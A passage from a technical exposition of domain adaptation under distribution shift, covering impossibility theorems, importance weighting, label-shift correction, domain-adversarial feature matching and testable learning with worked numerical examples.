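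If the target labels are all 0, the predictor "always 0" is perfect in the target and wrong on about 10% of the source, so λ is 0.10. If they are all 1, a cut-off of 0.85 is perfect in the target and wrong only on the roughly 5% of source inputs above 0.95, so λ is 0.05. Narrowing the intervals makes both values smaller. The divergence, however, is 1.9 out of a possible 2, because the region above 0.95 contains 5% of the source and all of the target. Each case has a good joint predictor, but the two predictors differ, and the learner can't tell which one it needs. Ben-David and colleagues prove this for any class that, on some set of inputs, forms a nested chain of more than two predictors, as thresholds do. They use similar examples to show that reweighting the source data can make a learner succeed or fail.

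A small divergence and a small λ are together enough to guarantee a low target error, even for a learner that simply picks the predictor with the lowest source error. That source error is at most λ, because the learner could have picked the best joint predictor h\*, whose source error is at most λ. With plenty of data, the Ben-David bound then limits the target error to 2λ + ½ d_HΔH, which is 0.09 if λ is 0.02 and the divergence is 0.1. This argument does not use covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues call that assumption "in a sense irrelevant" here, since it cannot replace a small divergence or a small λ and adds nothing once both hold.

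Adaptation can succeed even when the divergence is large. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, consider a source spread evenly through a cube and a target confined to a flat slice of it. Two linear classifiers with boundaries just either side of the slice disagree on all of the target and almost none of the source, so the divergence is close to its maximum. But the source has inputs arbitrarily near every point of the slice. If the chance of each outcome changes smoothly with the input, nearby source cases reveal the target outcomes as the sample grows. Smoothness connects the source to the target here, as a small divergence does in the bound. By their analysis, source labels are of little use where the target includes regions that the source does not reach, even to a learner who knows both input distributions exactly.

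### When source and target inputs overlap

Both constructions keep the source and target inputs apart, which may seem unfair, because a learner can't be expected to know the outcomes of inputs that never appear in the source. Ben-David and colleagues reply that giving the missing points a very small probability in the source would not change the constructions much. If their total probability is one in a million, a source sample of 10,000 still misses them all 99% of the time. This only partly answers the objection, because a large enough source sample would include them.

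Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, gave a stronger one. In their theorem, every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. The two domains have the same deterministic outcome rule. The learner also knows that the target outcomes are either all 0 or all 1, so a single labelled target case would be enough to find a perfect predictor. Yet if there are |X| possible inputs, no learner can keep its target error to ε with probability 1 − δ on all such problems when the source and target samples together number fewer than

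√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| ),

for any ε and δ that add up to less than ½. Forty yes-or-no features give about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the learner needs at least 810,000 cases. With a hundred features, it needs about 900 trillion.

Urner (2013) sets out the proof in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*. It divides the possible inputs at random into two equal halves and gives outcome 0 to one half and 1 to the other. Source inputs are spread evenly over both halves, and target inputs over only one. To find out which half, the learner needs a target input that also appears in the labelled source sample. Without such a match, it has no information about the target's outcome. One match is enough, but with forty binary features and 400,000 cases from each domain, the expected number of matches is only about 0.15. As in the birthday problem, where a group of 23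 people probably contains two with the same birthday, the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the sample needed for a likely match grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

The divergence in this theorem is trivially zero because the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", which disagree on every input, and the set of all inputs has probability 1 in both domains. λ is ½, since each constant predictor is wrong on about half the source. Because λ is not small, the theorem is consistent with the claim that a small divergence and a small λ together suffice. It also shows that overlap and covariate shift may be of no practical use with the data anyone can collect, even though they would determine the target outcomes given unlimited data.

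Real outcomes seldom vary arbitrarily from one input to the next, and assuming some smoothness reduces the number of cases required. Suppose the inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and two points can have different outcomes only if they are at least 1/9 apart. The theorem then holds with 10^d in place of |X|. The minimum is about 775 cases in six dimensions and nearly 8 billion in twenty.

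A nearest-neighbour predictor gives each new input the outcome of the closest source case. Urner proves that it succeeds without any target data if outcomes are smooth in this sense and the source probability of every box-shaped region is at least some fixed fraction of its target probability. The number of source cases needed still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Unlabelled target inputs can replace many of the labelled source cases if the learner knows a class that contains a perfect target predictor with some margin around its boundary. The method divides the input space into small boxes, discards source cases in boxes without target inputs, and fits a predictor to the rest. The labelled sample then needs to be only about as large as in ordinary learning, apart from a factor that depends on the overlap between source and target. The unlabelled sample must be large enough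 to reach nearly all the boxes that matter.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The two-target argument does not depend on an adversary choosing the target to defeat the learner. If a fair coin decides between A and B before the learner starts, every learner has an average error of exactly ½. The argument does require both targets to be serious possibilities. If A has probability 0.95, a learner that predicts A's outcomes has an average error of only 0.05.

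The learner's data can't support the figure of 0.95. Both targets make the data equally probable, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at 19 to 1 no matter how much source data or how many target inputs the learner sees. Someone who started with even odds would also keep them. The preference for A must come from something other than this data, such as experience with similar problems or knowledge of what causes the outcomes.

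In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) build a theory around such preferences. They object that worst-case analyses put too much weight on hard but rare problems. In their model, the learner starts with a probability distribution over combinations of source, target and outcome rule, and aims for a low average target error. The best learner updates these probabilities using its data and predicts the most probable outcome for each target input. Its remaining uncertainty about the target outcomes sets a lower limit on the average error of any learner.

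In one example, the inputs lie on a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates the two outcomes. All angles of the line are equally likely, and the source covers a quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, it shares no inputs with the source, but the best learner's average error is still 0 because opposite points always have opposite outcomes. If the target is a neighbouring quarter, the average error is 0.125. Half the time, the line crosses the source quarter and the learner can locate it exactly. Otherwise, it crosses the target quarter at an unknown place, and the best guess is wrong on a quarter of the target on average.

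This theory shows how much a learner can gain from knowing how the domains are related, but someone has to supply that knowledge. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often can't specify the probabilities precisely, though they expect some can, for instance when the two domains have related graphical models.

The impossibility theorems show that certain assumptions cannot guarantee that adaptation will succeed. They don't estimate how often real shifts are harmful, which is an empirical question, and adaptation could still work well on most of the problems people face. Ben-David and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and infer that some similarity between the domains must be responsible. But the theorems do mean that past successes support a prediction about a new target only if it resembles the earlier ones.

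### Estimating accuracy without target labels

The two-target argument also shows that we can't reliably estimate how accurate an existing predictor is in the target, which would at least tell us when not to use it. A predictor with 3% error in A has 97% error in B, but any error estimate computed from the same data must be the same for both. The estimate is therefore off by at least 47 percentage points in at least one of them.

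Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, consider a learner who knows the source distribution and the target's input distribution perfectly. They show that the learner can determine every classifier's target accuracy if and only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, fixes the probability of each outcome given each target input. If two different sets of these probabilities remain possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each. Determining the accuracy of arbitrary classifiers is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the target.

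It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, even if the only candidates are covariate shift and label shift. At the clinic described earlier, half the patients are ill, and 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a fever. At a second clinic, only 18% of patients have a fever, and nobody has diagnosed them yet. A rule that declares everyone healthy has an error equal to the share of patients who are ill. Under label shift, a fever rate of 18% means that 10% are ill. Under covariate shift, 90% of the feverish patients and 10% of the others are ill, as at the first clinic, so 24.4% are ill overall. The data fit both assumptions equally well. A rule that diagnoses illness from fever, however, has an error of 10% under either assumption. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with normally distributed inputs.

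The paper also proposes a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence, for classifiers that report a confidence with each prediction. The method finds the confidence level at which the share of source cases below it equals the classifier's source error. It then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below that same level. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method depends on the relation between confidence and error staying roughly the same, and the impossibility result implies that it must fail for some shifts.

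*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) reports that existing methods for making such estimates often severely overestimate accuracy when the true accuracy has dropped. The paper instead computes a deliberately cautious upper limit on the error, rather than a best estimate. In its experiments, the limit remained valid and informative even for drops in accuracy as large as 70%. But it cannot be valid for every target. The larger of a predictor's errors in A and B is always at least ½, so any limit below ½ computed without target labels is wrong for one of the two.

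## Reweighting data and learning shared features

Since no method works for every target, any method that uses unlabelled target inputs must assume something about how the source and target domains are related. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, and a similar correction assumes label shift. Domain-adversarial training learns features that have the same distribution in both domains and assumes that outcomes depend on those features in the same way in each. These assumptions are all partly about target outcomes, which the learner doesn't have, so its data can never confirm them.

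### Importance weighting

Importance weighting counts some source cases more than others so that the source resembles the target. Suppose a visitor asks 100 people on a city's main square whether the city is overpopulated. The 80 who live in the centre say yes, and the 20 who live on the outskirts say no. If half the city's residents live in each area, we count each person from the centre 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each person from the outskirts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The share of yes answers falls from 80% to 50%, which is correct for the city.

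The same correction works for a predictor's error. Write p_S and p_T for probabilities in the source and target, and let 1[h(x) ≠ y] be 1 when h is wrong and 0 when it is right. The target error is a sum over all inputs and outcomes:

ε_T(h) = Σ p_T(x) · p_T(y|x) · 1[h(x) ≠ y].

Under covariate shift, p_T(y|x) equals p_S(y|x), so we can replace one with the other. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) then gives

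ε_T(h) = Σ p_S(x) · p_S(y|x) · w(x) · 1[h(x) ≠ y], with w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

The weighted error is an average over source cases in which a mistake on input x counts w(x) times. If we know the weights, which depend only on inputs, we can estimate this error from labelled source data alone. A learner can also choose its predictor by minimizing the weighted error.

Dividing by p_S(x) requires overlap, meaning that every input that occurs in the target also has some probability in the source. If nobody from the outskirts crosses the square, no weights can recover the opinions of outskirts residents. The public goods game has the same problem, because none of the dictator offers came from people reading its instructions.

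Overlap matters when medical researchers use treated patients as the source data to estimate how untreated patients would have fared with a treatment. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (Johansson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a treatment that only people over 30 received. If age affects the outcome, those patients' records may not show what the treatment would do for younger people. Overlap also becomes harder to achieve and check as researchers record more characteristics.

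### The cost of large weights

Overlap can hold and still be too thin to be useful. Suppose only 2 of the 100 people on the square come from the outskirts. Each of them now counts 25 times. The weighted share of yes answers is still 50%, but if one of the two had said yes, it would have been 75%. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative. It gives 64 for the survey with 20 people from the outskirts, and about 8 for the survey with two.

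Kouw and Loog describe a more extreme example. The source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target inputs have the same mean but a larger variance. The two distributions overlap everywhere. But if the target variance is 4, about 5% of target inputs lie more than 4 units from zero, and a source sample of 10,000 contains fewer than one such case on average. A source case at 4 would have a weight of about 200, compared with 0.5 for a case at 0. Once the target variance exceeds 2, the weights have infinite variance, and a single case can decide which predictor the learner chooses.

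A common compromise is to raise every weight to some power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots raises the effective size of the survey with two people from the outskirts from 8 to 64, but changes the estimated share of yes answers from 50% to 87.5%. The best power depends on unknowns such as how noisy the outcomes are, so *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) fits a model for each of several powers and averages them.

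Weighting is unnecessary if a linear model is correct for every input, because the same coefficients are then best for any distribution of inputs and weighting only adds noise. Weighting can help when no model in the class fits everywhere, so that training has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern in a simulated covariate shift in *SKADA-Bench*. A flexible classifier trained on the source alone was 88% accurate in the target, and seven ways of reweighting the data gave between 85% and 89%. With a linear classifier, reweighting helped significantly.

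In practice the learner also has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. An input's weight is then c/(1 − c), where c is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the input came from the target. When c is near 1, a small error in c changes the weight a lot, since 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and 0.99 gives 99.

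Reweighting is harder when inputs have many features, partly because the weights reflect every difference between the domains, including those unrelated to the outcome. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first use the source labels to learn a few features that predict the outcome, then compute weights from those features alone. Their error bounds show how much less data this could require. For functions of moderate smoothness (an index of 2 in their notation), and ignoring logarithmic terms, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with five features and 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, times as much with a hundred. The faster rate requires the learned features to keep everything in the input that is relevant to the outcome. Across six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared.

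### A pair of targets that reverses the result

Ben-David and colleagues constructed two problems in which reweighting has opposite effects. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with outcome 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. Target inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1]. The predictors are again thresholds, but now they predict 1 below the cut-off and 0 above it.

With plenty of source data, plain training produces a cut-off of 0.7. That rule is wrong only on the 10% of source inputs above 0.9, while predicting 1 everywhere would be wrong on 20%. Reweighting gives source cases above 0.9 a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0. The cases above 0.9 all have outcome 1, so the learner now predicts 1 everywhere.

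| Target outcomes | λ | Target error, plain training | Target error, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| All 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

If the target outcomes are all 1, covariate shift holds and reweighting corrects a predictor that was wrong about every target case. If they are all 0, covariate shift fails, because inputs above 0.9 have outcome 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it cannot determine whether reweighting will help or do harm. The Ben-David bound for plain training is uninformative in both cases because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error. Half the divergence is 0.9, which makes the bound 1.2 in the first row and 1.1 in the second.

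The second row is a weaker argument than the first, because plain training succeeds there by luck. Its mistakes in the source happen to match the target's new rule. Someone with good reason to believe that covariate shift holds should reweight.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, ill patients look the same in both domains and so do healthy ones, so a fixed classifier flags the same share of each group as it did in the source. Suppose it flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and at a new clinic it flags 62% of all patients. If a share p of these patients are ill, then

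0.62 = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p),

which gives p = (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.7. We have estimated how common the illness is without diagnosing anyone at the new clinic.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this calculation to any number of outcomes. Each possible prediction supplies one equation, and solving them together gives the new outcome frequencies. The method requires that every outcome in the target also occur in the source and that the equations have a unique solution. In the paper's motivating example, a pneumonia classifier is trained on data in which 0.1% of patients are ill. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. If it catches 80% of true cases, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.02% and a January prevalence of about 6.2%.

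An inaccurate classifier can still be used, but the estimate is less precise when the two flagging rates are close, because the formula divides any sampling error by the difference between them. With 1,000 patients at the new clinic, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 2.6 percentage points for the classifier above. It is about 16 points for a classifier that flags 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones. Prevalence can't be estimated at all from a classifier that flags the same share of both groups.

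Once we know the new frequencies, we can correct the predictions. If half the source patients were ill and 70% of the new ones are, ill source patients get a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and healthy ones a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and we retrain the classifier with these weights. Alternatively, we can adjust the classifier's probabilities directly. A 50% probability of illness under the old frequencies becomes 70% under the new ones.

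The main alternative estimates the frequencies by maximum likelihood. It starts from the source frequencies, computes each target patient's probability of illness, uses the average as the new prevalence, and repeats. In the example, the estimated prevalence rises from 0.5 to 0.57, then 0.62, and eventually 0.7. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes these two approaches as the state of the art. It adds that maximum likelihood needs a classifier whose probabilities are reasonably accurate, a condition that later work rarely mentions. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) uses the equations to compute a range of plausible weights instead of a single estimate, which shows how much uncertainty a limited sample leaves.

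But this range covers only sampling error, and label shift itself may not hold. Suppose many patients at the new clinic have a second, harmless condition that raises the false positive rate to 40%. If 55% of patients were ill, the classifier would flag 62% of all patients, and the calculation would still give an estimate of 70% ill. Under label shift, this classifier must flag between 20% and 80% of patients, so a large sample with 90% flagged would show that something else had changed. But 62% is within those limits, so the change in the false positive rate would go undetected.

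### Training features to hide the domain

Neither correction helps if a hospital buys a new scanner whose images all look slightly different from the old scanner's. None of the new images would occur in the old data, though a radiologist would see the same organs in both. Many methods therefore try to learn features that describe only what the domains share.

The best-known method of this kind is domain-adversarial training, from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). It uses a neural network with three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into features, an outcome predictor predicts the outcome from those features, and a domain classifier uses the same features to predict whether the input came from the source or the target. The outcome predictor trains on labelled source cases, and the domain classifier trains on inputs from both domains.

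The feature extractor is trained to produce features that make the outcome easy to predict and the domain hard to predict. Training normally adjusts each part of a network in the direction that reduces the error. A "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the domain classifier flips the sign of the adjustment passed back to the feature extractor. As the domain classifier learns to tell the domains apart, the features therefore change to make that harder.

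If training succeeds, the domain classifier does no better than chance, so the estimated divergence between the two sets of features is 0. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes such methods as minimizing the first two terms of the Ben-David bound, the source error and the divergence. The third term, λ, now depends on the features, because it is the smallest joint error of any predictor that uses them. Training can increase λ, and there are no target outcomes to use to keep it small.

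### When matching features makes things worse

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which λ rises from 0 to 1. Source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0], with outcome 1 above −0.5 and 0 below it. Target inputs are uniform on [1, 2], with outcome 1 below 1.5 and 0 above it. A predictor that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere is correct for every case in both domains.

Now let the feature be x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. The features then have the same uniform distribution on [0, 1] in both domains. But the outcome is 1 for features above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target, so any prediction based on the feature is right in one domain and wrong in the other. A predictor's source and target errors therefore add up to 1, so a predictor with no source error is wrong about every target case.

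Using 2 − x as the feature for target inputs would have worked. The features again match perfectly, and now the outcome is 1 when the feature is above 0.5 in both domains. The training objective measures only source error and divergence, and both can be zero with either choice of feature, so minimizing it doesn't favor the choice that works.

Matching can also hide a lack of overlap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes inputs in a square centred on zero. The source fills the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target fills the other two. Suppose the source outcome is 1 in the lower right and 0 in the upper left. Either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate alone then predicts it perfectly. Each coordinate also has the same distribution in both domains, so checking either one for overlap would reveal no problem. But in the target, a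 rule based on one coordinate always makes the opposite prediction to a rule based on the other.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, half the outcomes are 1 in each domain, so a difference in outcome frequencies can't explain the failure. Such a difference causes a further problem. Suppose 50% of source cases and 70% of target cases are ill. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any predictor that uses them predicts illness for the same share of patients in both. The gaps between that share and the two true shares add up to at least 20 percentage points. Each domain's error rate is at least as large as its gap, so the two error rates also add up to at least 20 percentage points. If the source error is 0, the target error is at least 20%.

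Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound that also covers features that match only partly:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(outcomes) − d_JS(features))².

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much the two domains differ, from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the outcome frequencies differ at least as much as the features do. It is often weak. With perfectly matched features and illness rates of 50% and 70%, it shows only that the joint error is at least 0.015, while direct counting shows that it is at least 0.2. A lower bound on the joint error doesn't mean that adaptation fails, since a 20% target error could still be much better than the error without adaptation.

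The researchers then tested domain-adversarial training on images of handwritten and printed digits from three collections that differ in how often each digit appears. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for about ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, although these four runs alone do not show that the different digit frequencies caused the decline. Stopping training at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak requires target labels.

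*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that only match features and minimize source error "fundamentally flawed" when outcome frequencies differ between domains. It proposes instead that the features of ill patients should have the same distribution in both domains, as should those of healthy patients. A method can then correct the outcome frequencies before matching the features. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training on several domains, and compares the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes instead of the inputs alone. Where target outcomes are missing, a method must first estimate them, and wrong estimates can make badly matched features look well matched.

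### Performance on real data

Feature matching is still in use. For example, *Unsupervised Adaptation of 3D CT Foundation Models for 3D CBCT Segmentation* (2026) uses an adversarial method to adapt models from one type of medical scan to another. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tested several methods for classifying the risk of mass shootings on incidents from a new data source. Reweighting and CORAL, which matches the correlations between features, both failed. Only domain-adversarial training detected any signal, and its best version missed more than half of the highest-risk incidents.

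Lalou and colleagues' broader comparison covers 20 methods that do not train deep networks, on 51 pairs of real domains. Reweighting often performed about as well as no adaptation, perhaps because many of the domains lacked overlap. Methods that move the source data onto the target had more varied results. On a collection of newsgroup posts, two of them raised accuracy from 59% to 97%. On simulated label shift, these methods were between 57% and 73% accurate, compared with 85% for plain training. Simple linear transformations were the safest choices on average and brought modest gains.

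Better starting features may matter more than the adaptation method. *PAS* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which the best pre-trained models outperformed the best adaptation methods, even without target data. A model trained on a very wide range of images may have already seen cases like those in the target, which would make the shift smaller than it looks.

Most adaptation methods also have settings to choose, and without target labels researchers can't measure which settings work best on the target. They use substitute scores instead, such as weighted accuracy on the source. They can also adapt the model to the target, use its predictions there as labels, adapt back to the source, and check how many of the original source labels it recovers. This round-trip check had the highest correlation with true target accuracy, 0.71, when Lalou and colleagues compared six such scores. Weighted source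 accuracy was second at 0.56, and three scores had almost no correlation. Choosing settings by a substitute score instead of target labels lowered some methods' accuracy by up to 10%. Even with the two best scores, true accuracy could be anywhere between 50% and 100% when the score was close to 1.

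## Testable learning, which certifies a predictor or refuses

The methods described so far output a predictor whatever the target looks like, and without target labels nobody can tell whether it works. A learner that may refuse first checks whether the source data are enough to predict outcomes for the target inputs, and outputs nothing if they aren't. Klivans and colleagues call this testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. Their algorithms can certify a low target error without target outcomes, provided that one predictor in the class is right in both domains.

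### What a TDS learner must do

The learner receives labelled cases from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a predictor h. The user sets an error limit ε and a failure probability δ in advance, and the learner has to meet two conditions:

- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then the target error of h is at most ε.
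- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

A learner that always rejects is trivially sound, because it never outputs a bad predictor. Completeness rules out such a learner, but it still allows a learner to reject a target whose inputs differ only slightly from the source's, even if its predictor would have been perfect there. A rejection is therefore not evidence that the predictor is bad.

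Soundness limits how often the learner accepts a bad predictor, but a large share of the predictors it accepts can still be bad. With δ = 0.01, a learner could accept in 1% of runs on some hard target and be wrong every time it does. Someone who tried many such targets and kept only the accepted predictors would have only bad ones. A smaller δ makes these acceptances rarer. In ordinary learning we could run the learner several times and keep the predictor that does best on fresh labels, but here there are no target labels. Klivans and colleagues instead take a majority vote over repeated runs, which makes δ as small as we like but multiplies the error limit by four.

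The definition makes no assumption about the target inputs, but it requires the source inputs to follow a distribution that the learner knows in advance. This is usually a standard Gaussian, where the features are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, or the uniform distribution over all combinations of d yes-or-no features.

The guarantee also depends on an assumption about the outcomes. In the realizable case, one predictor in the class makes no mistakes in either domain, so the joint error λ is 0. In the agnostic case, λ can take any value, and soundness only requires the target error to be at most some multiple of λ, plus ε. Since the learner can't estimate λ, accepting a predictor in this case doesn't certify any particular error rate.

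### Why comparing the inputs directly is too expensive

Testing whether the source and target inputs have the same distribution, and accepting only if they do, takes far too much data, as does estimating the total variation distance. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto note in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) that testing whether n yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed takes about 2^(n/2) samples, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 features. With continuous features, no finite number of samples is enough.

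Their alternative is to look only for differences that a limited class of simple rules can detect. For example, one could check whether patients with a certain disease differ from the general population in a way that a small decision tree could describe. If the class has VC dimension v, about v/ε² samples are enough to find any rule whose probability of holding differs by more than ε between the two distributions, however many possible inputs there are.

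The HΔH-divergence is a comparison of this kind, in which the rules are the disagreement sets of the class H. A simple TDS learner based on it picks the predictor with the lowest source error, estimates the divergence, and accepts if the estimate is small. By the Ben-David bound, the target error is then at most 2λ + ε, or ε in the realizable case. This learner needs only a moderate amount of data, but all known algorithms for computing the divergence take exponential time, even for basic classes such as linear rules and decision trees. Klivans and colleagues therefore looked for ways to certify a predictor without computing the divergence.

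### Counting target inputs in the disagreement region

Suppose that source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], that H contains all threshold predictors, and that the same threshold is correct in both domains. The highest source input with outcome 0 is 0.695, and the lowest with outcome 1 is 0.704. A gap of this size is typical with about 220 source cases. The true threshold must lie in the gap. Every threshold in the gap gives the same prediction for any input outside it, so those outcomes are certain. The gap is called the disagreement region because the remaining candidates make different predictions only there.

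Suppose the learner picks a threshold of 0.70 and looks at 1,000 target inputs. If 8 of them fall in the gap, the predictor is wrong about at most 8, so a learner with an error limit of 5% accepts. If 600 fall in the gap, the source data don't determine the outcomes of 60% of the target inputs, and the learner rejects. The threshold might still be right about all 600, but the data don't show that it is. If there were no shift, about 9 of the 1,000 inputs would fall in the gap and the learner would accept, as completeness requires.

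This count can certify a much lower error than the Ben-David bound. When the target inputs were uniform on [0.2, 1.2], half the divergence was 0.2, so the bound allowed an error of 20% even with λ = 0. The gap contains about 0.9% of those target inputs, so the TDS learner accepts, and its predictor is wrong on at most about 1% of the target. A fifth of the target inputs lie above 1, where there are no source data, but every threshold in the gap predicts 1 there. That inference depends entirely on the assumption that one threshold is right in both domains.

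The general algorithm has three steps.

1. Fit a predictor to enough source data that its source error is at most ε′, a number much smaller than ε.
2. Find the inputs on which two predictors in the class disagree, even though each differs from the fitted one on at most ε′ of the source.
3. Reject if more than ε/2 of the target inputs are of this kind. Otherwise output the fitted predictor.

Completeness requires ε′ to be small enough that the disagreement region contains at most ε/2 of the source distribution. With thresholds and uniform inputs, the region is about 2ε′ wide, so ε′ can be about ε/4.

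The method also works well for linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre of a Gaussian source. The source data determine the direction of the boundary up to a small tilt, so the only uncertain inputs are those that such a tilt would move to the other side. With 100 features, most source inputs are about 10 units from the centre. If the learner knows the direction to within 0.001, such an input is uncertain when it lies within 0.01 of the boundary, as about 0.8% of the source does. Klivans and colleagues show that the number of source cases needed grows only as (d/ε)^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors.

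The method fails if the boundary can be anywhere. Suppose there are 100 features and the boundary is 10 units from the centre. The probability that a source input lies beyond it is below 10⁻²³, so all the source outcomes are the same and the learner can't determine in which direction the boundary lies. Any input at least 10 units from the centre might be beyond the boundary. About half of the source inputs are that far out, so the disagreement region is large enough that the learner would reject even without any shift.

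The solution is to treat this situation separately. If nearly all source outcomes are the same, the learner predicts that outcome everywhere and uses averages of powers of the inputs to check that few target inputs can be far from the centre in any one direction. The average fourth power of a standard normal variable is 3. Suppose the target inputs have the same average in every direction. An input that is 4 or more units out in a given direction contributes at least 4⁴ = 256 to the sum of fourth powers, so at most 3/256 of the target inputs, or about 1.2%, can be that far out. If the source outcomes show that the boundary is at least 4 units away, the constant prediction is wrong on at most about 1.2% of the target.

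### Matching moments

For richer classes, Klivans and colleagues rely entirely on averages like these, which are called moments. A moment is the average of a product of features, such as x₁² or x₁x₂³, and its degree is the number of factors in the product. The algorithm is short:

1. Compute every moment of the target inputs up to degree 2k, and reject if any of them differs noticeably from the same moment of the source.
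2. Otherwise, code the outcomes as −1 and 1 and fit a polynomial of degree k to the source cases by least squares.
3. Accept, and predict the sign of the polynomial.

To see why a good fit in the source carries over to the target, take two polynomials in one variable, 2x and x². Their squared difference is itself a polynomial:

(2x − x²)² = 4x² − 4x³ + x⁴.

The average squared difference is therefore 4 times the average of x², minus 4 times the average of x³, plus the average of x⁴. If x is a standard normal variable in the source, these three moments are 1, 0 and 3, so the average squared difference is 7. It is also 7 in any target where x has the same three moments.

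Such a target can be very different from the source. Suppose that in the target x is always −√3, 0 or √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A normal variable has probability 0 of taking any of these values, so the total variation distance is as large as it can be. But all the moments up to degree 5 match, and the average squared difference between 2x and x² is again 7. For any other two polynomials of degree 2 or less, the average squared difference is also the same in the target as in the source. This argument doesn't work for the absolute difference |2x − x²|, which is not a polynomial and whose average depends on more than these moments.

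The true outcome rule f is generally not a polynomial, because it jumps between −1 and 1. A polynomial that is close to f in the source could be far from it in the target, even if the source and target have matching moments. The method therefore works only for classes in which every rule f lies between two low-degree polynomials at every possible input. These two polynomials must also be close to each other on average in the source.

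The rest of the proof compares polynomials with each other. The gap between the enclosing pair is small in the source, so it is also small in the target, where f still lies between them. The fitted polynomial is close to the lower one in the source, so it is close to it in the target too, and therefore close to f there. Wherever the fitted polynomial has the wrong sign, it differs from f by at least 1, so the share of wrong predictions is at most the average squared difference between the two. The enclosing pair must exist, but the learner doesn't have to find it.

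Decision trees are the easiest example. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. If no path has more than k questions, we can write the tree as a polynomial of degree k. To bound a deeper tree from above and below, we cut every path after k questions. Putting the answer 1 at every cut gives a polynomial that is never below the tree, and putting −1 gives one that is never above it. The two differ only on inputs that reach a cut. If the features are like fair coin tosses, an input reaches any given cut with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A tree with 1,000 endpoints has at most 1,000 cuts, so with k = 17 the two polynomials differ on less than 1% of source inputs.

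### Running times

The table gives the main results of Klivans and colleagues for d features and an error limit of ε. O(·) omits constant factors, and Õ(·) also omits logarithmic ones. Isotropic log-concave distributions are a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. An intersection of linear rules predicts 1 only where every rule does.

| Class | Source inputs | Case | Running time |
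|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rules through the centre | Isotropic log-concave | Agnostic | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All linear rules | Gaussian | Realizable | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All linear rules | Gaussian, or uniform yes-or-no features | Agnostic | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ linear rules | Gaussian, or uniform yes-or-no features | Agnostic | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform yes-or-no features | Agnostic | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

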